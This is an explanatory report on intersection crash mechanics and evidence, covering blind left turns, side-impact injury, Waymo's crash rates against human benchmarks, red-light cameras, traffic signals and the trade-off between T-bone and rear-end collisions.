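At the braking rate used by Shetty and colleagues, even a driver who reacted instantly could not stop before the zone from 25 mph. A driver with a reaction time of 0.7 s would need 23.5 m to stop from that speed and would still be doing 21 mph on reaching the zone. With a reaction time of 1.5 s and a speed of 30 mph, which they consider typical, the car would enter the zone before its brakes acted.

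Replacing the oncoming driver with a computer helps but does not remove the limit. *Decentralized Modeling of Vehicular Maneuvers and Interactions at Urban Junctions* (Rahmani, Calvert and van Arem, 2025) simulated an automated car travelling at 50 km/h (31 mph) that could see only 10 m ahead. The car reacted in 0.5 s and braked at 10 m/s², close to the maximum for ordinary tyres, but it needed 16.6 m to stop and hit a crossing car. The researchers designed the scenario to produce a crash, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not indicate how often such crashes happen.

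Shetty and colleagues assume that the turning car follows a quarter circle at 4.5 m/s and sees further along the hidden lane as it turns. If it sees the oncoming car within roughly the first 28 degrees of the turn, it can still stop short of the conflict zone. If the two first see each other after about 49 degrees, an oncoming driver at 25 mph has enough room to stop. If they first see each other between those angles, neither can stop in time, and the researchers argue that speeding up would not reliably get the turning car out of the way either.

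### Whether automated cars need communication to be safe

Shetty and colleagues conclude that, without communication, even an automated car with perfect sensors and software cannot guarantee safety in this turn unless it waits for the queue to clear, which would hold up the traffic behind it. One target of their criticism is RSS, which requires a car to allow for anything it could reasonably fail to see. They find a similar problem when cars merge onto a motorway. On US Highway 101, the average gaps between cars were 27 to 43 m, but a merging car that planned for the worst case would have needed 76 to 94 m.

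They then consider a car that accepts a small risk. They based the limit on the San Francisco intersection with the most crashes of this kind, where ten happened between 2011 and 2017. With assumed traffic volumes, this came to at most 1.4 crashes per 100,000 turns. They also assumed 1,490 conflicts for every crash, which allows a 2.1% chance of a conflict per turn. If oncoming cars travel at 25 mph, the risk stays below this limit only when they arrive less often than about once every 48 s.

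The automated car does not know how busy the hidden lane is, so it has to watch the oncoming traffic before turning. To be 99.99% sure that the lane is quiet enough, it would have to see no cars for 443 s, or more than seven minutes. At 95% certainty, the same formula gives about 145 s, which is still roughly one full cycle of the Maryland traffic light. A car that already knew the usual traffic level, for instance from earlier trips, could skip this step. But in a busy lane with one car every 10 s on average, the chance of a conflict would still be about 10%, almost five times the limit.

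This part of the argument is weak because the model seems to leave out some of what keeps human drivers safe. The standard comes from the crashes of people who turned left at that intersection, and they presumably did not wait seven minutes for an empty lane. If the assumed traffic volumes are about right, they met the standard anyway. They could edge forward to see past the queue, for example, which Shetty and colleagues rule out because most traffic laws forbid entering an intersection with the intention of stopping there. Oncoming drivers may also slow down as they pass a queue that blocks their view.

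Results on real roads have since weakened the argument further. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has had far fewer intersection crashes than would be expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, without relying on V2V communication. This does not disprove the calculation, because a guarantee against crashing must hold even when a hidden car is in the worst possible place, whereas a crash rate also includes the many turns when the lane was empty or the oncoming driver slowed down.

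Beyond the lack of a guarantee, Shetty and colleagues argued that automated cars would have to reduce traffic flow considerably just to match human safety, and that these crashes would otherwise remain fairly likely. Low crash rates are evidence against that stronger claim, but they do not settle it for blind left turns, because an overall intersection rate does not show how many such turns the cars made, how long they waited or how often they took another route. Reporting the hidden vehicle by radio, as the researchers propose, could still prevent some of the remaining crashes or shorten the wait.

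### Why side impacts injure at lower speeds

In a frontal crash, the bonnet and the structure beneath it crumple and absorb energy before the damage reaches the people inside. *Injury Patterns In Side Collisions* (Thomas and Frampton, 1999) cites an estimate that a car's front can absorb five times as much energy as its side before injury occurs. Because energy grows with the square of speed, five times the energy corresponds to slightly more than twice the speed. An occupant on the struck side also has little room to move before hitting the interior.

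Thomas and Frampton examined British crashes from 1992 to 1998 in which a car occupant was killed or seriously injured. Side impacts accounted for 31% of the seriously injured survivors and 40% of the deaths, compared with 54% and 38% for frontal impacts. About two thirds of the people killed or seriously injured in side impacts were sitting on the struck side. Of those killed on the struck side, 89% had serious chest injuries and 70% had serious head injuries.

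Researchers usually measure crash severity by delta-V, the change in a vehicle's velocity during the impact. If a car hits the side of another car of equal weight and they move on together, the struck car's sideways delta-V is about half the striking car's speed. In the British collisions between cars, the median delta-V was 33 km/h for struck-side occupants who survived with serious injuries and 47 km/h for those who died.

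*Side Impact Characteristics in Modern Light Vehicles* reports a median delta-V of 25.4 km/h for seriously injured occupants on the struck side and 31.3 km/h for those on the far side. The risk of injury was more than twice as high on the struck side. For cars of equal weight, a delta-V of 25.4 km/h corresponds to a striking speed of about 51 km/h (32 mph), which is common on city streets. The studies used different samples of crashes, so the lower median does not mean that newer cars protect people less well. These medians describe only people who were hurt, so they do not show how likely an injury is at a given speed. Thomas and Frampton also caution that delta-V does not directly explain injuries on the struck side. The door can hit the occupant before the car as a whole has finished changing speed.

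Cars have become better at protecting people in side impacts. Brumbelow, Mueller and colleagues report that 97% of the 2016 models that IIHS tested earned a good side-impact rating. Vehicles with this rating have lower death rates in side impacts than others. Most of the serious injuries that still occurred in these vehicles came from impacts further forward than in the test, or from crashes that pushed the side further in towards the occupant. Where the impact lands depends on when each car enters the conflict zone. D moves about a metre every quarter of a second as it crosses C's path, so a quarter-second delay can determine whether C hits D's front wheel or the driver's door.

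## What the crashes of driverless cars show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes this mileage and its crash counts by type. It compares each count with a human benchmark, the number of crashes human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas.

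| Crash type | Injury crashes: benchmark | Injury crashes: Waymo | Difference | Airbag crashes: benchmark | Airbag crashes: Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle-to-vehicle, intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% | 241 | 12 | −95% |
| Vehicle-to-vehicle, front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% | 57 | 34 | −41% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% | 30 | 19 | Not statistically significant |

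The counts include every crash of each type, whoever caused it. Front-to-rear crashes are rear-end collisions, and the intersection category includes T-bones. A secondary crash follows from an earlier collision, as when a struck car slides into a third car. In an airbag crash, an airbag went off in at least one of the vehicles. Many airbag crashes are also counted as injury crashes.

Intersection crashes fell much more than rear-end collisions, so rear-end collisions account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth in the benchmark.

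### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo calculates human crash rates from police crash records and official estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where its taxis operate, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach for the first 56.7 million driverless miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types.

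Some parts of a city have more crashes per mile than others, so Waymo weights the human crash rate in each area by the distance its own cars drove there:

expected crashes = sum over all areas of (human crash rate × Waymo miles)

Across all five cities, this gives 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about 1,020 over the whole distance. Waymo's cars had 0.67 per million miles, or about 180 in total.

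The rates count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, each has crashed once in 100 miles, the same as a driverless car that travels 100 miles and then collides with someone. Counting crashes would give the humans one per 200 miles and the driverless car one per 100, which would make the driverless car look twice as dangerous as the human drivers.

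NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury figures to compensate. If it does this by dividing the police count by 0.68, removing the correction would lower the benchmark for rear-end collisions to about 115 and shrink the reduction from 48% to 23%. The reduction in intersection crashes would barely change, from 96% to 95%. Waymo does not correct the airbag figures, and they still show 41% fewer rear-end collisions. The reduction in rear-end collisions is therefore probably real, but its size is much less certain.

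The benchmark does not account for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. It includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and older cars without automatic emergency braking. It therefore compares Waymo with existing traffic, which is an easier standard than a sober, attentive driver in a new car.

### An independent count

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examines Waymo's crash record for IIHS, an insurer-funded research body. It uses the reports that NHTSA has required from operators of automated vehicles since 2021. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact, whereas human drivers in most states have to report only crashes that injure someone or cause more than about $1,000 of damage. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, no vehicle's speed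 changed by 1 mph or more.

To make the two kinds of record comparable, Teoh and colleagues merged duplicates, which reduced 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024 to 977 incidents. They then removed incidents on private property, incidents in which a person was driving, and events that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. They also removed two incidents that had no usable description, which left 736.

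The three researchers read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They ignored damage to expensive sensors, which an ordinary car does not have. Two had to agree on each answer, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, or 22%. These judgements are subjective, but they are consistent with the federal data, which mentioned police involvement in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest.

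Of the 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, which had covered about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas and years. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

The injury result is almost the same as Waymo's own figure of 82%, but the human crash rates used to calculate the two are very different. Waymo's benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.49. For San Francisco, the rates are 6.71 and 1.27. Part of the difference comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, which Teoh and colleagues did not make. They also used the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets where its taxis drive most.

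The area used for comparison may explain some of the variation between cities. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. Dense city streets generally have more crashes per mile than suburbs, so a comparison that includes the suburbs probably understates how well Waymo did in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but based on only two crashes.

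### Who ran into whom

Each two-vehicle rear-end collision has one striking and one struck vehicle, so human drivers as a group fill both roles equally often. In the urban areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers' rate was 0.43 per million miles for each role. Waymo's driverless cars ran into the vehicle ahead twice in 50 million miles, a rate 91% lower. Other vehicles ran into the back of a Waymo car 13 times, a rate 40% lower than the human one. With so few crashes, the second difference is not statistically significant (95% confidence interval: 65% lower to 3% higher).

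*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found a similar imbalance across all companies that report to NHTSA. The analysis includes rear-end crashes during driverless operation from 2021 to 2024 that involved an injury, an airbag deployment or a towed vehicle. Automated vehicles hit another vehicle from behind about once for every eight times they were hit from behind, a ratio of 0.121 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23).

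*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with trained operators on board. It lists only one collision in which the Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead, and this was a simulated collision in which another car cut in front and immediately braked.

These figures help explain why Waymo's rear-end collisions fell by only about half. A car that never hit the vehicle ahead, but was hit from behind as often as any other car, would still have half the usual number of rear-end collisions. The table applies Jang's ratio to Waymo's counts to estimate how often its cars hit the vehicle ahead and how often they were hit from behind. The estimate is rough because the ratio comes from earlier crashes and includes other companies' cars.

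| Rear-end collisions | Benchmark, each role | Waymo striking | Waymo struck |
|---|---|---|---|
| With injury | About 85 | About 10 | About 78 |
| With airbag deployment | About 28 | About 4 | About 30 |

On this estimate, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead almost 90% less often than human drivers do, but other vehicles hit them from behind about as often as they hit human-driven cars. Teoh and colleagues estimate 40% fewer rear hits, but their estimate is based on 13 crashes. It is unclear from the available data whether driverless cars are better than human drivers at avoiding being hit from behind.

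A stopped car sometimes has little chance to avoid being hit from behind. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report that Waymo filed with NHTSA about a collision in Scottsdale, Arizona, in June 2026. Waymo's car was waiting at a red light in a left-turn lane shortly before 3 a.m. According to Waymo, an SUV travelling at high speed crossed two lanes, entered the car's lane from behind and hit its right rear corner. An ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries.

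At an intersection, a car can do more to avoid crashes caused by other drivers' mistakes. Suppose that each intersection crash between two human drivers results from a mistake by one of them. On average, a driver would then be at fault in half of their crashes. A car that never made a mistake, but could not avoid anyone else's, would have half of the 404 expected injury crashes, or about 200. Waymo's cars had 15. Even if other drivers caused all 15, Waymo's cars avoided more than 90% of the crashes that other drivers' mistakes would be expected to cause.

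They could do this by braking for a car that runs a red light, or by waiting a moment after their own light turns green. They may also choose routes with fewer difficult turns. Waymo's benchmark adjusts for the area but not for the turns its cars make, so the crash counts cannot show how much each of these contributed.

Teoh and colleagues found the reverse order, with 70% fewer front-to-rear crashes and 61% fewer T-bone and angle crashes, although the confidence intervals overlap. They sorted crashes by how the vehicles made contact rather than by whether they met at an intersection. They also had data from fewer miles and only 42 crashes of the two types combined.

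Severity could also explain some of the disagreement, because Teoh and colleagues included many crashes in which nobody was hurt. If Waymo's cars often slow down before a side impact but don't avoid it, they would reduce injuries and airbag deployments more than they reduce the total number of crashes. Jang's analysis offers some support for this. When both vehicles were going straight on crossing roads, the automated vehicle was stationary at impact in 20% of crashes, compared with 0.4% for human-driven vehicles. A stationary car can still be struck in a T-bone, but it adds no speed to the impact.

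Another reason for the low injury counts is that driverless cars often travel empty. Of the 64 police-reportable Waymo crashes, 31 involved a car with nobody inside. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference between human-driven and driverless cars in the share of crashes that injure someone. But empty cars cannot explain why airbag deployments in intersection crashes fell by 95%, because these include airbags in the other vehicles.

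### Turning and slowing down

Jang compared the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data and so can include every company. This method shows whether a type makes up a larger or smaller share of automated vehicles' crashes than of human drivers' crashes, but not how often either group crashes.

Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless vehicles than for human drivers. The driverless share was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, depending on how serious a crash had to be to count. Kusano and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the largest reduction they found was in intersection crashes.

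The estimate depends heavily on how the crashes were classified. Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to classify each crash from the company's description. The classifications matched the coded federal data for 74% of the crashes that could be checked, but those data can't be used to check whether one vehicle turned across another's path. As a test, Jang counted every crash with another motor vehicle in which either one was turning left or making a U-turn. These crashes still made up a smaller share for driverless cars than for human drivers, at 0.57 to 0.76 times the human share. But after Jang reweighted the human crashes to match the conditions in which driverless cars operate, the driverless share was 1.24 times the human share. This test deliberately counts too many crashes, so it does not overturn the finding, but the finding is not secure without the model's classifications.

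An earlier analysis seems to show the opposite. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), whose results Jang summarises, compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. The automated vehicles were less likely to crash in most matched situations, but they were 1.98 times as likely to crash when turning and 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk. The sample included cars in which a human was still responsible for driving, so the result does not directly describe driverless taxis. The turning figure also covers all turns, while Jang's category covers only turns across another vehicle's path.

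Less is known about slowing down. Jang summarises a study of Californian crashes from 2014 to 2017, when automated cars still had test drivers. In most of these crashes, another vehicle hit the automated car from behind while it was stopped or almost stopped. In Teoh and colleagues' data, the Waymo car had already stopped in 28 of the 64 police-reportable crashes and was moving at 10 mph or less in another 12. These speeds do not show whether the car had just braked sharply or had been waiting at a red light.

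Jang's method, which uses the ratio of striking to struck vehicles, assumes that the way a vehicle brakes does not change how often others hit it from behind. PARTS's study of automatic emergency braking makes the same assumption. If driverless cars brake abruptly and are hit more often as a result, the ratio makes them look better at avoiding the vehicle ahead than they are.

Jang found no sign of this, because automated vehicles were stationary in 52% of their rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven ones. But a car hit while braking is still moving, so the lower share of stationary cars does not rule out the problem. Answering the question would require a record of each car's speed in the seconds before impact.

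### What is known about other operators

Crash counts alone cannot show how safe an operator is, because a company with more cars on the road will usually have more crashes. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily but other companies do not, so it is impossible to know how often their cars crash. Kidd told the radio station KJZZ (2026) that the missing mileage was the hardest part of the work. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* also describes Waymo as the only major robotaxi operator to release these figures.

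Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require mileage reports by month and location, with driverless and supervised driving listed separately. They also ask for standard crash categories, because having people read every description will become impractical as fleets grow.

More is known about Cruise, owned by General Motors, because California required it to report some of its mileage before it stopped driverless operation in October 2023. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used those figures to compare crash rates in San Francisco. Cruise's driverless cars crashed significantly more often per mile than human ride-hailing drivers, while Waymo's rate was lower than the human benchmark. Both companies had driven only about a million miles or less without a driver at that point, so the comparison covers early systems, but it is still a reason not to apply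 Waymo's results to driverless cars in general.

The mix of crashes also differed between the two companies. T-bones made up 12 of Cruise's 41 police-reportable driverless crashes (29%), compared with 11 of Waymo's 64 (17%). Front-to-rear collisions made up 17% of Cruise's crashes and 30% of Waymo's. Cruise drove mostly in San Francisco on streets with low speed limits, so some of the difference may come from the roads. When Jang left out the dominant operator, automated vehicles were still rarely the striking vehicle in rear-end crashes, but that estimate is very uncertain.

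Teoh and colleagues counted 10 police-reportable crashes for Zoox, another robotaxi developer, including those with a human supervisor in the car. Without the mileage, it is unclear whether that number reflects safe driving or a small fleet.

### Collisions that involve several driverless cars

Almost all the crashes above are between a driverless car and a human-driven one, so they show little about how driverless cars interact with each other. Those interactions matter more as fleets grow and their cars meet more often.

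On 6 December 2025, two Waymo cars touched on a dead-end street in San Francisco. KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* reports the company's statement that they made "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn and that nobody was inside. A third Waymo car, coming downhill, could not get past. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) reports that the third car appeared to have stopped when it sensed the other two. The three cars kept residents from driving out.

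The incident shows that two cars can fail to coordinate in a tight space even when they use the same company's technology. It also shows that stopping has limits as a safe response, since the third car avoided adding to the collision by stopping but did not help clear the street.

The cause of the contact is less clear. In California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*, the technology expert Banafa argues that automated cars follow rigid rules and cannot settle such moments with eye contact and body language, as people do. In this view, each car acts independently to stay safe, and too much caution can lead to indecision or minor bumps. That is plausible, but one car could also have misjudged its distance from the other. Waymo said only that it was looking into the incident. Telling the two explanations apart would require records of what each car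 detected and planned to do.

Teoh and colleagues mention two similar earlier contacts, both minor sideswipes between Cruise cars, in April and May 2023. With so few examples and no count of how often driverless cars meet, it is impossible to estimate how often those meetings end in a collision.

The crash in Phoenix on 16 November 2026 was far more serious, but it shows less about how driverless cars interact. Wong (2026), in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*, reported for the local station FOX 10 that police were investigating a crash near 20th Street and Van Buren that left one person with life-threatening injuries and two with lesser ones. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* combines accounts from four local stations. Surveillance video shows an oncoming vehicle hitting one of two Waymo cars stopped at the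 intersection at speed. Waymo told FOX 10 that the impact pushed its car into the next lane, where it hit the second Waymo car, and that the first car also hit the vehicle behind it. The person with life-threatening injuries was reportedly the driver of the SUV that caused the first impact.

The first impact pushed one Waymo car into the other, as it would have pushed any car of the same weight. Neither Waymo car had wrongly predicted the other's movements. The crash shows how a collision between two vehicles can also involve a third waiting in the next lane. Whether either Waymo car could have moved away in time depends partly on the SUV's approach speed, for which police had no estimate.

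Two Waymo cars were struck in nearby Tempe on 18 January 2026 in a crash that, as in Phoenix, began with a human driver. FOX 10 Phoenix's *2 Waymos involved in multi-vehicle collision in Tempe, suspected DUI driver arrested* reports that a driver ran a red light and hit a car on the crossing road, injuring the three people inside, and that this collision led to the two Waymo cars being struck. Police arrested the 20-year-old driver on suspicion of driving under the influence.

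## How preventing one collision can cause another

A driver who brakes hard for a crossing car may stop in time but be hit from behind. Suppose car D pulls out from its stop sign when car C is 35 m from the conflict zone, travelling at 15 m/s. Car E follows 12 m behind C at the same speed. C and E each have a reaction time of 1.0 s and can brake at 6 m/s². If C brakes at that rate, it stops 1.25 m short of the zone. E needs a gap of 15 m to stop behind C but has only 12 m, so it hits C at 6 m/s, after D has left the zone undamaged.

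The table compares this with two other things C could do.

| What C does | Result with D | Result with E |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | C hits D's side at 15 m/s | E probably runs into the wreck |
| Brakes at 6 m/s² until it stops | C stops 1.25 m short of the zone | E hits C at 6 m/s |
| Brakes at 5.2 m/s² for 2 s, then rolls on at 4.6 m/s | C enters the zone 0.1 s after D leaves it | E comes within 3 m of C |

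If C and D were the only cars, C should stop, because that works whatever D does next. With E behind, C should instead slow just enough for D to get out of the way. That plan fails if D stalls halfway across, since C would then hit D's side at about 4 m/s even if it braked fully at the last moment. It also fails if E is less than 9 m behind. C therefore needs to predict what both D and E will do, although E is visible only in C's mirror.

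Braking hard is still much better than hitting D at full speed. The choice is harder when D has only edged forward and may stop again, because an emergency stop could then cause a crash that would not otherwise have happened. Designers have to decide how likely a side impact must be before an automated car brakes that hard, and a tailgater is a reason to set the threshold higher.

### The dilemma zone at a yellow light

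Drivers face a similar choice when a traffic light turns yellow. They risk a right-angle collision if they continue and a rear-end collision if they stop (Akgungor and Mercan, 2021). The National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025) list drivers' estimates of those risks, and of the chance of a fine, among the factors behind red-light running.

*Dilemma Zone Warning System* (2022) credits Gazis, Herman and Maradudin with the first model of the dilemma zone, in 1960. They defined it as the stretch of road where a driver who sees the light turn yellow can neither stop comfortably at the line nor safely clear the intersection.

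A car is in the dilemma zone when it is too close to the stop line to brake comfortably and too far away to reach the line before the light turns red. A car at 15 m/s with a reaction time of 1.0 s and a comfortable braking rate of 3 m/s² needs 52.5 m to stop. If the yellow lasts 3.0 s, the car can travel 45 m at that speed before the red. The dilemma zone therefore runs from 45 to 52.5 m before the line, assuming that an all-red period gives any car that has crossed the line by then enough time to leave the intersection.

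The zone disappears when the two distances are equal. For a yellow of length Y, this means

v × Y = v × t + v²/(2a), so Y = t + v/(2a)

The yellow must last at least 3.5 s for a car travelling at 15 m/s and about 5.2 s for one at 25 m/s, so a light timed for the slower speed still leaves a fast driver with a dilemma.

A longer yellow can also lead to a rear-end collision. If the yellow lasts 5 s, a car travelling at 15 m/s can either stop or go on if it is between 52.5 and 75 m from the line when the light turns yellow. *Driver Behavior During Yellow Change Interval* (2005) calls this stretch an option area. If two cars are in it and the first driver stops while the second decides to go, the second car may hit the first.

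Even so, a longer yellow light can reduce red-light running. In Philadelphia it cut violations by 36%, according to IIHS's *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash risk associated with red light safety cameras* (2025), and adding cameras cut the remaining violations by 96%.

### Red-light cameras

A red-light camera photographs cars that enter an intersection on red, and the owner receives a fine. This gives drivers another reason to stop, and some stop abruptly. Studies of these cameras therefore show what happens when more drivers stop and risk a rear-end collision instead of running the light and risking a T-bone.

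The main US before-and-after study, the Federal Highway Administration's *Safety Evaluation of Red-Light Cameras* (2005), covers 132 intersections with cameras in seven places in California, Maryland and North Carolina. Cities tend to put cameras where crashes have been unusually frequent, and crashes at such sites often fall the next year anyway (regression to the mean). To allow for this, the researchers estimated how many crashes would have happened without cameras, using each site's own record and the records of similar intersections.

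| | Expected without cameras | Recorded with cameras | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-angle crashes | 1,542 | 1,163 | −24.6% |
| Right-angle crashes with definite injury | 351 | 296 | −15.7% |
| Rear-end crashes | 2,521 | 2,896 | +14.9% |
| Rear-end crashes with definite injury | 131 | 163 | +24.0% |

The right-angle group includes left turns in front of oncoming traffic. There were 379 fewer right-angle crashes and 375 more rear-end crashes, so the total for the two types hardly changed. Among crashes with definite injuries, there were 55 fewer right-angle and 32 more rear-end crashes.

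To compare the two effects, the researchers estimated the cost of each crash in 2001 dollars. A right-angle crash with an injury cost $64,468 on average, and a rear-end crash with an injury cost $53,659. Without injuries, the rear-end crash was more expensive, at $11,463 against $8,673. Cameras still produced a net saving in crash costs of about $39,000 per intersection per year, or $50,000 when the researchers left out crashes that only damaged property. This was largely because right-angle crashes caused injuries far more often. Of the crashes expected without cameras, 23% of the right-angle ones involved a definite injury, compared with 5% of the rear-end ones.

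Rear-end crashes increased in all seven places, by between 7% and 38%, although several of the local increases were too uncertain to be conclusive individually. The change in right-angle crashes ranged from a 40% fall to a 1% rise. If cameras cut right-angle crashes by 25% and increase rear-end crashes by 15%, the total falls only where there are more than six right-angle crashes for every ten rear-end crashes. The 132 intersections had almost exactly that ratio. The saving was greater at sites with a higher proportion of right-angle crashes.

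Later reviews found a similar trade-off. Cohn, Kakar and colleagues (2020), in *Red light camera interventions for reducing traffic violations and traffic crashes*, combined results from 38 studies, most of them American or Australian. Right-angle crashes fell by 24%, rear-end crashes rose by 19%, and total injury crashes fell by 20%. However, the reviewers rated only five of the studies as having a low risk of bias. In studies that controlled better for other influences, the fall in right-angle crashes was not statistically significant.

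The strongest challenge to red-light cameras comes from Houston, where voters ended the city's programme in 2010. Gallagher and Fisher (2020), in *Criminal Deterrence When There Are Offsetting Risks*, used 12 years of police data to study how collisions changed afterwards. Because a referendum removed the cameras, the timing of the removal did not depend on a recent run of crashes at any one intersection. According to Morel (2020), in *You don't have to put on the red-light cameras*, angle collisions at the former camera sites rose by about 26% relative to intersections that had never had a camera, and all other collisions fell by 19%. The total number of collisions did not change, and neither did public safety once Gallagher and Fisher accounted for injury severity.

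The Houston result comes from one city, so it does not overturn the reviews' finding of fewer injury crashes, but it makes the size of that benefit less certain. Both the reviews and the Houston study found fewer T-bone collisions and more rear-end collisions. Gallagher accepts that cameras could be worthwhile at intersections with many T-bones year after year, though he would rather redesign the intersection.

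Automatic emergency braking in the following car should reduce the extra rear-end crashes that red-light cameras cause. Hu and Cicchino (2025), in *Impact of automatic emergency braking on the benefits of red-light safety cameras*, combined 35 earlier studies and found that cameras increase rear-end crashes by 21% when no cars have automatic emergency braking. They calculate that the increase would still be 13.5% if every car had it. This projection draws on two separate sets of crash data and assumes that automatic braking works as well against the sudden stops that cameras cause as it does in other rear-end situations at traffic lights.

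### New traffic signals

Replacing stop signs with a traffic signal has a similar effect. The signal separates crossing traffic, but it also makes drivers on the main road stop where they used to drive straight through. A 2008 evaluation of 45 rural intersections in California and Minnesota found 77% fewer right-angle crashes and 58% more rear-end crashes after signals were installed (reported in Srinivasan, Lan and Carter, 2014, *Safety Evaluation of Signal Installation With and Without Left Turn Lanes*).

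Their own study shows that the increase is not inevitable. They compared crashes before and after North Carolina installed signals at 117 intersections on two-lane roads, again correcting for regression to the mean. The state also added at least one left-turn lane at 67 of these intersections.

| Change in crashes | Signal only (50 sites) | Signal and left-turn lane (67 sites) |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | +43% | −29% |
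| Frontal impact (two definitions) | −57% to −58% | −55% to −61% |
| Injury and fatal | −36% | −52% |

The frontal-impact group includes left turns in front of oncoming cars. Without a turn lane, a car waiting to turn left blocks traffic that has a green light, and every driver behind must notice and stop. A turn lane takes the waiting car out of their way. The state did not choose the sites for turn lanes at random, so other differences may explain part of the result, but the contrast in rear-end crashes is large. The main obstacle is money, since a turn lane can raise a project's cost from $60,000 to $600,000.

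On faster roads, the increase in rear-end crashes may be larger. The Institute for Transportation's *Development of CMFs for Traffic Signal Installation at High-Speed Intersections* (2025) compares 73 Iowa intersections that have signals with 813 that do not, all with a speed limit above 45 mph on at least one approach. After adjusting for traffic volume, the intersections with signals had 44% fewer broadside crashes but 3.7 times as many rear-end crashes. Most of the signals were too old for a before-and-after comparison, so these differences may partly reflect the conditions that led engineers to install them. On undivided roads, intersections with signals had 76% more rear-end crashes, which is within the range of earlier studies, but only 12 of the 73 were on such roads.

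### A controller that watches the car behind

Where there is no turn lane, a car waiting to turn left could at least take account of the driver behind it. *Situation-Aware Left-Turning Connected and Automated Vehicle Operation at Signalized Intersections* describes a controller that does this with a rear camera, which measures the following car's acceleration and time headway (how many seconds behind that car is). From these, the controller calculates the probability that the following driver is aggressive, starting from 50%.

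The calculation compares how well the measurements fit two typical drivers. The aggressive one accelerates at 2 m/s² and follows 1 s behind, while the other slows at 2 m/s² and stays 2 s behind. Each acceleration has a standard deviation of 4/3 m/s². On acceleration alone, a follower holding a steady speed fits both equally well, so the probability that it is aggressive stays at 50%. A follower accelerating at 1 m/s² fits the aggressive pattern about 9.5 times as well as the other, which raises that probability to 90%.

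If the car behind seems aggressive, the controller looks for a gap in the oncoming traffic that the turning car can use as soon as it arrives, without stopping in the lane. A roadside camera reports the oncoming cars by radio. The controller then adjusts the turning car's speed to reach the gap in time, going up to 5 mph over the limit if necessary. At the stop line, the car checks the oncoming lanes again and waits if the gap has closed. Without that check, it could avoid a rear-end collision but turn into the path of an oncoming car, causing a T-bone collision.

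The researchers tested the controller in a simulation of an intersection in Clemson, South Carolina, with a 30 mph limit. The following driver always behaved aggressively, could not change lanes, and braked only when very close. They ran the simulation 30 times for each level of oncoming traffic. The table compares the controller with an automated car that minimised its own travel time but ignored the follower.

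| Oncoming vehicles per hour per lane | Abrupt braking by the follower | Follower's average travel time |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | −27% | −58% |
| 800 | −20% | −52% |
| 1,000 | −27% | −62% |

These results do not show how much the car gained from watching the follower, because the car with the controller also received information from the roadside camera and the comparison car did not. Knowing about gaps in advance would help any left-turning car. Every follower was aggressive, so the test could not show how often the controller would misjudge a calm driver. The researchers counted abrupt braking instead of collisions, and most of the abrupt braking remained.

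### The courtesy stop

A driver can also contribute to a collision by stopping for someone else, as the van driver in the opening section did. In a courtesy-stop crash, a driver in one lane stops to let another vehicle turn or pull out, and a vehicle in the next lane hits the one that was let through.

It is hard to tell from crash statistics how common this is. The vehicle that stopped does not collide with anything, so the crash is classified under the federal categories as an ordinary angle crash between the other two. Police also tend to record the cause as a mistake by the driver who was waved through. The Institute for Transportation found that failure to yield on a left turn was the main cause of 62% of angle crashes at the Iowa signals where drivers may turn left through gaps in oncoming traffic. That category does not distinguish drivers who misjudged a gap from drivers who were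 waved through.

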